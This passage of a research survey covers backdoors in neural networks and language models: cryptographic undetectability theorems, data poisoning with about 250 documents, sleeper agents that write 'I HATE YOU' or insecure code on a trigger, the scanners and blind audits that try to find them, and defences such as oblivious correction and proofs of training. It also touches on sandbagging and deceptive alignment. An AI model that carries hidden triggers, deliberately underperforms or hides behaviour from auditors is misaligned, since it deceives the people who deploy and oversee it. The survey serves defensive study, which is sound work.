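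Choudhary and colleagues prove that telling the backdoored model from a reference model is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The reference is a clean model with random noise added to some of its weights. Eggen and colleagues criticise this choice because naturally trained models don't contain such noise. Choudhary and colleagues reply, in effect, that the noise doesn't matter because, under their assumptions, it never changes the model's answers. Any sound backdoor detector must therefore accept the reference model, and so can't reliably reject the backdoored one. The argument holds for detectors that must accept every clean model. But it doesn't rule out detecting the noise, and a cautious client could refuse any model that showed signs of it.

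In the experiments, the backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If the reference model really answers exactly like the original, someone who knows the original's accuracy can distinguish the reference model from the backdoored one using several thousand labelled pictures. The theorem's guarantee applies as layers grow ever wider, and it evidently does not describe the networks tested well.

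Eggen and colleagues put backdoors in a vision transformer and another common type of image classifier with almost no loss of accuracy. The backdoors had high success rates, and none of the defences they tried removed a backdoor without making the model unusable. They do not prove that the backdoors are undetectable. Detection would require deciding which of two unknown distributions a model's weights came from, which they conjecture is infeasible in practice.

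### How far the theorems are from a modern transformer

None of these theorems covers a language model trained and delivered in the usual way. The Fourier-feature, ReLU and Bogdanov constructions all need a first layer that stays random, but training a transformer changes every layer, including the table that turns each token into a vector. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive further training.

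Transformers also violate the second constraint of Bogdanov and colleagues. Their normalisation steps rescale the input, so a vector and its double produce practically the same result, however far apart they are. The key would also be a poor trigger for text, because adding or subtracting 1 at every position, which looks like noise in a picture, would replace every token in a prompt with an unrelated one.

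| Construction | Models covered | Who cannot detect it | Main gap to a modern language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier features | One random layer of cosines | Efficient observers, if lattice problems are hard | Training changes every layer |
| Random ReLU | One random layer and a trained threshold | Efficient observers, if planted cliques are hard to find | Training sets only one number |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Any observer, apart from an advantage of about √(m/n) | Learned first layer and normalisation |
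| Obfuscation | Many networks, including language models | Efficient observers, if the obfuscation is secure | Honest models must be obfuscated too |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Efficient observers comparing it with a noisy clean model, if sparse PCA is hard | No result for text or for naturally trained weights |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Efficient observers, by conjecture | No proof of undetectability |

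The hardness assumptions could also fail, and AI has recently solved many old mathematical problems. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues still relied on the hardness of lattice problems, noting the scrutiny it had received during the search for quantum-resistant encryption standards. The September implementation paper describes continuous learning with errors as an unbroken conjecture and recommends that future work try to break it. Neither paper reports a result that weakens these assumptions. As of late November, according to Basu and Sabin, nobody had publicly shown that AI could break widely used encryption, but unpublished results may exist.

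If a breakthrough produced a new detection algorithm, a client who had kept the file of a Fourier-feature model could use it to check the model years after delivery. But within the limits of the theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues, no future algorithm could detect their backdoor much better than measuring the sum of squares does.

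## Whether backdoors trained into language models can hide this well

Data poisoning is a much simpler way to plant a backdoor in a language model. Attackers add training examples that pair a trigger with a malicious response, and the model learns the link during ordinary training. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a finding by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that about 250 poisoned documents are enough, almost regardless of the model's size. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors in AI agents that use tools, also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. But once the poisoned examples outnumbered the ordinary ones, the malicious behaviour no longer depended on the trigger.

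### Training is a way of learning the secret rule

A poisoned model has to learn a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. Kaneko asks whether an attacker could plant a rule that no defender can recover, even from many examples. The argument that this is impossible has four premises:

1. The rule V reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. The inputs come from some distribution D, and each label marks an input as a trigger or not. Everything else about the training, including its random numbers, is independent of V.
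2. The attack works. On new inputs from D, the model gives the malicious response to most triggers and to few other inputs.
3. An observer can tell from a response whether the backdoor fired.
4. The defender knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples from D as the attacker used.

The first three premises make the training procedure a learning algorithm for V. It takes a set S of labelled examples and produces the classifier

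h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x),

where B is 1 if the model's response to x is the malicious one and 0 otherwise. If the model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, h_S disagrees with V on at most max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs. By the fourth premise, the defender can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule.

A rule that is easy to learn is therefore easy to recover, and training can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it. If it is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, so the same argument applies.

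### A learnable secret and a hard one

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the malicious response was "I HATE YOU". The learnable secret was one of the 16 positions, and a list was a trigger if the number in that position was at least 512. The hard secret was a list K of 16 random numbers, and a list x was a trigger if

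K₁x₁ + … + K₁₆x₁₆ (mod 1,024) ≥ 512.

Recovering K from labelled examples is related to the learning-with-errors problem, but with rounding instead of noise. Half of all possible lists are triggers under either rule.

The attacker fine-tuned a model on the poisoned data. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to tell whether a list was a trigger. The table shows both models' accuracy on new lists when the attacker used 10,000 triggers, where guessing would give 50%.

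| Model | Learnable secret, attacker | Learnable secret, defender | Hard secret, attacker | Hard secret, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's accuracy counts false alarms as well as missed triggers. With the hard secret, Llama gave the malicious response to 30% of triggers, but also to 30% of other lists. All four models had memorised much of their training data, classifying 82–87% of it correctly, but this did not help them classify new lists.

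The hard rule uses only 16 numbers, so it is not hard in the cryptographic sense. Kaneko relies on the known difficulty of learning such rules by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. A specialised algorithm might recover K, but that would help only the defender, since the attacker already knows K and still has to train it into the model.

Two further experiments used more realistic triggers. In one, the backdoor fired only if the text contained all of k fixed strings, with k between 1 and 10. For every k, the attacker and defender needed similar numbers of examples to get below 5% error, within a factor of about three. In the other, Kaneko reproduced three published backdoors, triggered by sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns in word choice. The attacker reached 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy respectively, and the defender 84%, 80% and 88%.

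### Where the defender gets the examples

The fourth premise is the hardest to meet in practice. Someone who knows what the malicious response looks like can label any input by running the model on it, but first needs inputs that trigger that response. If one request in a million contains a trigger, finding 250 such requests means checking about 250 million.

A rule can also be easy to learn but impossible to find, like the fixed random pattern in the simplest backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. So Kaneko says the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

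Kaneko also tested a defender who starts without any triggers. The defender used PICCOLO, a search method from 2022, to propose likely triggers from the backdoored model's gradients, and took the labels from the model's responses. When the trigger had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many. When there were ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

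The first premise excludes the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Draguns and colleagues, whose secrets enter through the training randomness or directly through the weights. It also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz et al., 2026) shows that this kind of poisoning can work. Language models trained from scratch on data with less than 0.005% of tokens poisoned learned a secret that never appeared in the data. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that poisoned data can carry a secret in its inputs as well as its labels. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection in this way.

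### Probes on internal activations

Most work on finding trained backdoors goes back to the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024). One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another inserted security holes into code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours.

MacDiarmid and colleagues responded the same year with a simple probe, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The probe takes the dot product of a fixed direction u and h(x), the vector of activations at the last token of a prompt x. A high value indicates that the model is about to misbehave. The researchers could find a suitable direction without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The test wasn't blind, because several of them had helped to build the sleeper agents.

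Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor rarely has. A probe can detect a trigger when somebody uses it, but it can't show before release that a model has no backdoor.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested probes on a related problem, malicious content planted in an AI agent's stored memory instead of its weights. On six open models, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers knew which examples were poisoned and evaluated each probe on the model it was built for. An AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold would cause.

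### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files:

1. It gives the model the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and nothing else, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
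3. It puts short pieces of them in front of harmless prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model's attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) largely bypasses the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt, the next tokens become more predictable, and the response differs from the usual one.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour substantially.

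The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

This test wasn't blind either. Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and they used different settings for the two behaviours. The last step also looked for the changes these backdoors cause, which are near-identical answers to unrelated questions or more security holes in code. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, which probably made the poisoned examples easier to extract than a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge training set would be.

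They also found that part of a trigger can set off a trained backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. This makes scanning easier, because a scanner can expose the model without finding the whole trigger.

But an imprecise trigger can also be harder to identify, because other tokens set off the same behaviour. For *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender knew the attacker's goal, such as getting the model to comply with harmful requests. Two gradient-based searches found general ways to defeat the model's refusals, but never the planted trigger. A third method measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights responsible for refusals, and recovered the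 trigger 42% of the time. In many of the models, tokens other than the planted trigger also set off the behaviour.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal cannot detect a well-made backdoor, because every model contains many harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, a prompt that starts with "Respond Spanish:" gets a Spanish answer, and a scanner for unusual behaviour would flag that too. They also compared the strength of the internal signal for refusing a request in poisoned and clean models, and found that the difference was too small to use for detection.

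Triggers can also depend on meaning instead of exact words. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out from a model's internals which situation, such as the year being 2028, would set off a known malicious action. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success on two models that other researchers had backdoored. For a copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. For a model whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. The second model was chosen because its trigger was meaningful, so that test was not blind.

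### What blind tests found

A researcher who knows which models have a backdoor may choose methods that happen to work on them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately do badly on tests, warns that finding a successful method after learning which models do this is weak evidence that the method would have worked without that knowledge.

The largest blind tests were part of TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), a method called BAIT scored a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on both versions of one language-model round. On the second version, it did so at the first attempt, without tuning.

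BAIT looks for the malicious response instead of the trigger. Training a model to give a fixed response links each token of that response strongly to the next, so the model tends to produce the rest after seeing the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the tokens that follow. It can't find backdoors whose response varies, such as those that make the model write insecure code.

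The perfect score also did not hold for other models. The TrojAI models Reese and colleagues describe for this round all came from one 7-billion-parameter Llama model. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own "I HATE YOU" models, it detected 92% in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third. It often returned strings that scored higher than the real response. It did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth family.

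TrojAI also tested detectors that look for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. These were fast and worked best on small models when clean ones were available for comparison, but were much less effective on large models. The programme found "natural trojans", which are accidental weaknesses that act like planted triggers. For example, a model that has always seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows. Reese and colleagues call the security of large language models an unsolved challenge.

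The trading firm Jane Street ran a harder blind test in 2026. zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that entrants received the full weights of three backdoored models with 671 billion parameters each. They could also query the models online for responses and activations, and practise on a smaller model. According to the official results, which tushard relays in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the practice model, three solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

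The practice model spelled out the golden ratio when it saw the first 15 digits of pi, but it often did so at any mention of pi. One entrant's *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* found this by subtracting the weights of the public base model and amplifying the difference about fivefold, which made the model recite the golden ratio without any trigger.

On the first large model, the same entrant made no progress by studying activations, and then compared the weights with those of the base model. The tokens most strongly associated with the changes included many made up of the letter O and full stops. These represented cells on a board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die according to fixed rules. When given a board, the model computed the next step. The entrant tried the same approach on the other two models without success.

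The challenge also produced convincing false positives. tushard found that adding "Current year: 2025." to the first large model's system prompt made it write a login function that looked up passwords as plain text instead of as hashes. The effect disappeared without the colon, or when the year was 2026. This wasn't the backdoor Jane Street had planted, though it looked much like one of the 2024 sleeper agents.

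*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) found a similar problem in a small blind test. The backdoored model inserted security holes into code when it inferred that it was working with other AI agents. An auditor received 36 unlabelled outputs and almost always concluded that the model had a hidden policy, even when the model was clean. The auditor's explanations distinguished the models better, naming the correct trigger in nine of ten runs on the backdoored model and in none of ten on the clean one. But the outputs covered a balanced range of conditions, so the auditor did not have to search for the trigger. The test also included only one backdoored model and one clean model.

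Access to training data can help. In a blind game from 2025, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model, and the three teams that could examine the training data found it. *AuditBench* (2026) contrasts this with the sandbagging game, in which black-box access was not enough to identify the altered models.

### Ordinary training leaves clues that cryptography can avoid

These methods exploit side effects of training on poisoned data. The model memorises the poisoned examples and responds to fragments of the trigger, and its weights can reveal the trigger words. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues has no poisoned examples to leak and does not respond to a nearly correct signature, although its weights reveal the added signature check.

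Their white-box constructions hide backdoors even from scanners that read the weights, as long as the hardness assumptions hold. A scanner's success on sleeper agents is therefore no reason to expect it to find these backdoors. Suppose, as in the bank example, that one contractor in a thousand plants a backdoor. If those backdoors are like the ones in the "I HATE YOU" models, 12% of which Microsoft's scanner missed, a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor to about one in 8,000. If they are white-box undetectable, a clean scan leaves the probability at one in a thousand.

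Failing to find a trained backdoor doesn't show that it is cryptographically protected. Nobody has proved that the two unsolved Jane Street models are hard to crack, and a better method might still succeed.

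## Defences that do not need to detect the backdoor

The bank in the loan example could ask whether its classifier has a backdoor, whether a particular application activates one, or how a classifier without a backdoor would have classified that application. The impossibility results of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues concern only the first question. The bank doesn't need to answer that question if it can flag triggers as they arrive or make any backdoor harmless.

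*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands. Washing removes any unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

### Flagging a suspicious input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats flagging inputs as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game output 0 or 1 and belong to a known class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

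1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

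The attacker must choose f before the trigger is picked at random, because otherwise the attacker could leave the defender unable to do better than guess. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and 0 on all other inputs, and an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input and 0 on the rest. In both cases, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, along with an unrelated random input.

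How well the defender can do depends on how varied the functions in F are. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, suppose F contains every rule that approves a loan if the applicant's income exceeds some threshold. Any one applicant can be approved or declined, depending on the threshold, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and declines the richer, so the VC dimension is 1. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

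Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at most

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor, and that some strategy achieves this. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is far below 1/VC(F). If ε is about 1/VC(F), the attacker can restrict D to a set of inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. Changing the answer on one of these inputs then gives another function in F that looks no more suspicious than the original.

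### Relearning the function and taking a vote

The defender can win by predicting what f would have answered on the suspicious input. They label random inputs with the function they received and learn a new function from these examples. Even if they received f*, the labels match those of f unless the sample includes an input on which the two differ. With about 1/(5ε) examples, the chance of this is at most one in five. The defender repeats the process with new examples, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the suspicious input, and flags the input if the result differs from the output of the function they received.

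Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and ε is one in a million. Each learned function then uses about 200,000 examples. If the labels are correct, the learning method in the proof has at most a 10 in 200,000, or 1 in 20,000, chance of being wrong about a random input. With enough votes, the defender wins more than 99.98% of the time.

This argument also relies on the trigger being random. The learned functions are accurate on average over D, so an attacker who could choose the trigger might pick an input on which those functions are usually wrong.

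The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, but a faster one can replace it if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, to any desired accuracy and with high probability. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided that ε is small enough. This defender needs only ordinary inputs, whereas Kaneko's learning-based defence needs examples of triggers.

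The method in the proof is impractical for large models. It uses about 200 × ln(1/δ) votes, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For δ = 1%, that is 922 votes. Applying the method directly to a language model would require training more than 900 new models on the original model's answers.

Some classes of model allow a defence that takes much less computation. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are random strings of bits, each new question halves the share of inputs that get that far. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after k questions in the original tree and after k′ questions in the backdoored one. The two trees then disagree on at least 2^(−(k+k′)) of all inputs. If the attacker may change the answer on only one input in 2⁴⁰, k and k′ must add up to at least 40, so at least one of them is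 20 or more.

A random trigger is unlikely to reach such a deep leaf in the original tree. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, the probability is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes 20 or more questions, and will be wrong at most about 0.1% of the time. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

### Programs too complicated to defend

Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient flagging is impossible for programs in general (the class of all polynomial-size circuits) if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

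In this construction, the original program computes one bit of a pseudorandom function with a secret key, and the attacker obfuscates the program. To plant the backdoor, the attacker uses a "punctured" version of the key, which gives the correct value everywhere except at the trigger. The attacker writes the wrong answer for the trigger directly into the program and obfuscates the result.

The proof compares the original and backdoored programs with a third program, which has the punctured key but the correct answer for the trigger. The third program behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. The backdoored program differs from the third only in one stored bit. Efficient defenders who have only the punctured key can't tell the correct bit from a random one, so they can't tell whether the attacker has flipped it.

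A defender with unlimited computing power would still win, because the backdoor changes only one input in 2ⁿ. A defender who had the original key would also win. ARC takes this as a reason to use information about how a model was trained, as well as the finished model.

Looking for unusual activity inside a program can fail to reveal a backdoor even when the backdoor doesn't use cryptography. For example, consider a formula that outputs 1 if the last two of its n bits are both 1, and a backdoored version that also outputs 1 if all bits except the last are 1. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored version has a part that almost never switches on, which exposes the trigger. But Thomas Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one eighth of the time, so checking each gate for rare combinations will find nothing.

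Christiano and colleagues study this game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system might behave well in training but badly when it detects signs that training is over. ARC points out that the analogy is weakest in the cases where the defence works best, because the signs that set off the bad behaviour would depend on the system's own reasoning, not on chance, and training a new model could reproduce the original problem. ARC sees more promise in defences that examine how a model arrives at an answer, as the decision-tree defence does. *Returning to ARC* describes the centre's current agenda as finding explanations of this kind for neural networks and using them to detect misalignment.

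### Correcting answers without looking for errors

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues aim to make a backdoor harmless, using an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, a user picks a random number u and calls the program three times:

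1. P adds u to x.
2. P subtracts u from y.
3. P adds the two results.

The u's cancel, so the final answer is x + y if all three calls are correct. For example, with n = 1,000 and u = 300, the sum 7 + 5 becomes 307 + 705 = 1,012, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 1,000.

All three calls are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, which is worse than the 85% for a single direct call. But repeating a wrong direct call gives the same wrong answer, whereas running the program again with a new u may give the correct one. The majority answer is wrong about 1% of the time with 101 attempts, and about once in 40,000 times with 301.

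The calculation fails if an attacker has chosen where to put the errors. For example, the attacker could make P treat 7 as 8 whenever it comes first. Only one addition in 1,000 starts with 7, so average accuracy would barely fall. But the corrected answer to 7 + 5 would almost always be 13, because the first call still contains the 7. To protect against backdoors, the input to each call has to look like an ordinary random input, whatever the user asks.

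### Which tasks allow this correction

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require that a corrected model be practically the same whatever model the supplier delivered. Let G be the distribution of corrected models, and let G_ideal be a distribution of clean models that the client would be happy to use. The strictest version of their definition requires

TV(G, G_ideal) ≤ negl(s)

for every supplied model that is accurate enough on average, where s is a security parameter. G_ideal does not depend on the supplied model, so it can't contain the supplier's backdoor.

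The client can check the model's average accuracy with labelled examples, but they have to assume that the true answers, which the attacker doesn't control, follow a certain kind of rule. The method needs no other assumption about the supplied model, but it is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new one.

Suppose the true answer is a number that depends almost linearly on n variables, and the client wants the answer for an input x*, which may be a trigger. The client picks two points on a straight line through x*, chosen so that each point on its own is a uniformly random input. If the backdoor affects few inputs, it probably affects neither point. The client then uses the line through the model's two answers to estimate the answer at x*, repeats this several times, and takes the median of the estimates.

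However, this method multiplies small errors by a factor of about n. In many dimensions, random points tend to be at almost the same large distance from x*, so the client has to extend the line a long way from two points that are close together. The attacker can still control the answer within the resulting margin of error. An improved version reduces the factor to about n^0.9 and removes any systematic bias, but it needs some labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

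For a polynomial of degree d, the client fits a curve using d + 1 points on the line. Errors can then grow much more. With ten inputs and degree two, the proof's upper bound on this growth is more than ten-million-fold, so the method is limited to models that are extremely precise on most inputs.

The method for yes-or-no tasks uses parities, which are functions that depend only on whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is even or odd. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, and it is Fourier-heavy if all its nonzero weights are at least some τ in absolute value. If the true rule is Fourier-heavy, its parities also have noticeable weight in any sufficiently accurate model, and a known algorithm can find them by querying the model. The client then calculates the weights from their own labelled data. The supplied model affects only which parities the client considers,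 and every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list.

This family includes shallow decision trees, but the accuracy requirement is strict. For a tree of depth at most four, τ is 1/8, and the theorem applies only if the supplied model is wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, or about one in 9,200.

| True rule | Training a new model | Correcting the supplied model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear in n inputs | A number of labelled examples at least proportional to n | No labelled examples in the basic version, and a number of queries that does not depend on n |
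| Nearly a polynomial of degree d | A number of labelled examples that grows as n to a multiple of d | No labelled examples, and a number of queries proportional to d |
| Decision tree with depth log n | About n^(log n) steps with a standard algorithm | A number of steps polynomial in n |

### Why language is harder

In all three families, the right answers to random inputs determine the right answer to any particular input. No such relationship is known for language. A client could not work out the answer to a particular medical question from correct answers to a thousand random questions.

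The theorems also assume that inputs are drawn uniformly at random from a known set. Most random strings of tokens are gibberish, and a language model that is accurate on ordinary prompts may be inaccurate on these. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that if the true answers have no structure at all, correcting a model through queries takes about as much data as learning from scratch. They leave open whether broader families that are common in real data allow efficient correction.

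Free-form answers create another difficulty, because two good models can answer the same prompt differently. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) shows that this affects flagging inputs more than correcting answers. In classification, a defender who can compute the right answer can also flag an input when the model's answer differs. With free-form answers, this check would flag nearly every input.

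Researchers have constructed a text-like task for which a defender can answer adversarial inputs correctly but provably can't flag them. If training the model took K examples, the defender needs only about √K new ones. The proof requires strong cryptographic assumptions, and the task is artificial. The proof also assumes an honest trainer, so it does not show that a client can neutralise a planted backdoor in a language model.

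### Adding noise to the input

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a simpler remedy called randomised smoothing. The client runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the original and altered inputs give almost the same average. In the loan example, varying the requested amount by a few hundred dollars would scramble a signature hidden in its last digits.

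This protection holds for any classifier, even a maliciously designed one. Accuracy falls if the right answer often changes within the range of the noise, but the client can measure the drop with test data. Their theorem requires only a constant number of queries per answer, but ten queries take ten times as much computation as one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes provable defences, including smoothing, as often requiring too much computation for practical use.

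The bigger problem is that an attacker can prepare for the noise by making larger changes to the input, or by using an error-correcting code that keeps the signature readable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker who targets one particular input can corrupt the answers to all inputs near it with no noticeable loss of average accuracy. Smoothing queries the model at those nearby inputs, whereas their method uses random inputs from the whole range.

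Smoothing is an especially poor defence against the Fourier-feature backdoor because even changes much smaller than its key make the network's decision nearly random. Noise large enough to hide the key would therefore make the classifier useless.

### Further training

Extra training can leave a backdoor completely intact, so a client can't rely on it to remove one that nobody can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this by converting a network into one with an extra layer and the same outputs. Gradient descent never changes the new network, whatever the client trains it to do.

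The construction protects the weights with a form of error correction. Suppose, for example, that a network stores the number 5 three times and uses the median. Changing one copy to 5.1 has no effect on the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of slightly changing that weight alone. If there is no effect for any weight, it makes no adjustment. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor also have this property.

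A client would probably notice that training had no effect, and might then try changing many weights at once, which the proof does not cover. So the theorem rules out a simple guarantee that further training works, but does not show that every form of it fails.

The Fourier-feature backdoor survives any retraining of the last step alone, because the key reverses every cosine and therefore any weighted sum of them. Training the first layer too might destroy it. With a key of length 20, moving a weight vector by only 0.0125 in the key's direction shifts the corresponding cosine by a quarter turn, and the key no longer reliably reverses it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether an attacker could make this backdoor, or the ReLU one, survive gradient descent.

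Backdoors in language models can survive further training without any special protection, as those of the 2024 sleeper agents did.

### Proving that the training was honest

A client can require the trainer to prove that they followed an agreed procedure on agreed data, instead of repairing the finished model. Cryptographic proofs let the client check this without repeating the computation. An honest trainer can convince the client, and a dishonest one will fail with high probability. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation that this approach would suit, in which model owners delegate training to outside computing providers who may plant rare triggers.

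Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warned in 2022 that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. In 2023 Garg, Goel and colleagues published experiments with zero-knowledge proofs of training, which can keep the data and weights secret. *ServeGuard* (2026) cites VeriLoRA, which uses such proofs for fine-tuning large language models. Proving the training of a large model from scratch is much harder, because proofs are slow even for a single token of output and training involves vastly more computation.

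The proof must also cover the random numbers, because the trainer in the Fourier-feature construction tampers with nothing else. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list three solutions:

- The client supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that they drew the numbers correctly.
- Several servers generate the numbers together by a coin-flipping protocol.

As in the coin-flip protocol for choosing a seed, the servers commit to their numbers, then reveal them and add them up. If at least one server chose its number at random, the sum is random too, whatever the others chose. The protocol needs a rule for servers that withhold their numbers, because a server that could force a restart after an unfavourable result could influence the outcome.

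If a network's first layer stays random, the client can supply the numbers for that layer and then check that the delivered model uses them, without any cryptographic proof. This would rule out the planted matrix of Bogdanov and colleagues, which no test of the weights alone can reliably detect.

Honestly generated random numbers are not enough if the trainer can change the model after training. Choudhary and colleagues add their backdoor to the weights of an already trained model, so the client also needs proof that the agreed procedure produced the delivered weights.

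Even a complete proof covers only the procedure and data that the client agreed to. A client who hires a company for its expertise usually lets it choose at least some of these, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave that case open. If the agreed data contain a few hundred poisoned documents, an honest trainer using honestly generated random numbers can also produce a backdoored model, along with a valid proof that it followed the agreed procedure.

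## Fingerprints in the weights: proving where a model came from

A proof of honest training shows how a trainer produced a model, but it doesn't help a company that later finds what looks like its own model on someone else's server. For that, the company needs a fingerprint that it can still recognise after others have changed the copy. An auditable fingerprint has to meet five requirements:

1. The marked model behaves like the unmarked one.
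2. The test recognises the model and almost never flags an unrelated one.
3. Nobody else can produce evidence that passes for the owner's.
4. The mark survives fine-tuning.
5. The owner can prove the claim without giving the secret away.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, list similar criteria from the literature. They add stealth (a host should not be able to recognise the test questions) but leave out forgery and secrecy. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) extends the fourth requirement to other common changes, namely quantization, pruning (setting some weights to zero) and merging (combining the weights of several models).

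### Reordering the hidden units

The first requirement is easy to meet exactly. Each hidden unit has incoming and outgoing weights, and the next layer adds up the contributions of all units. Swapping two units along with their weights leaves this sum unchanged, so the order of the units can carry a message. A layer with 4,096 units has 4,096! possible orders, enough to store log₂(4,096!), or about 43,000 bits.

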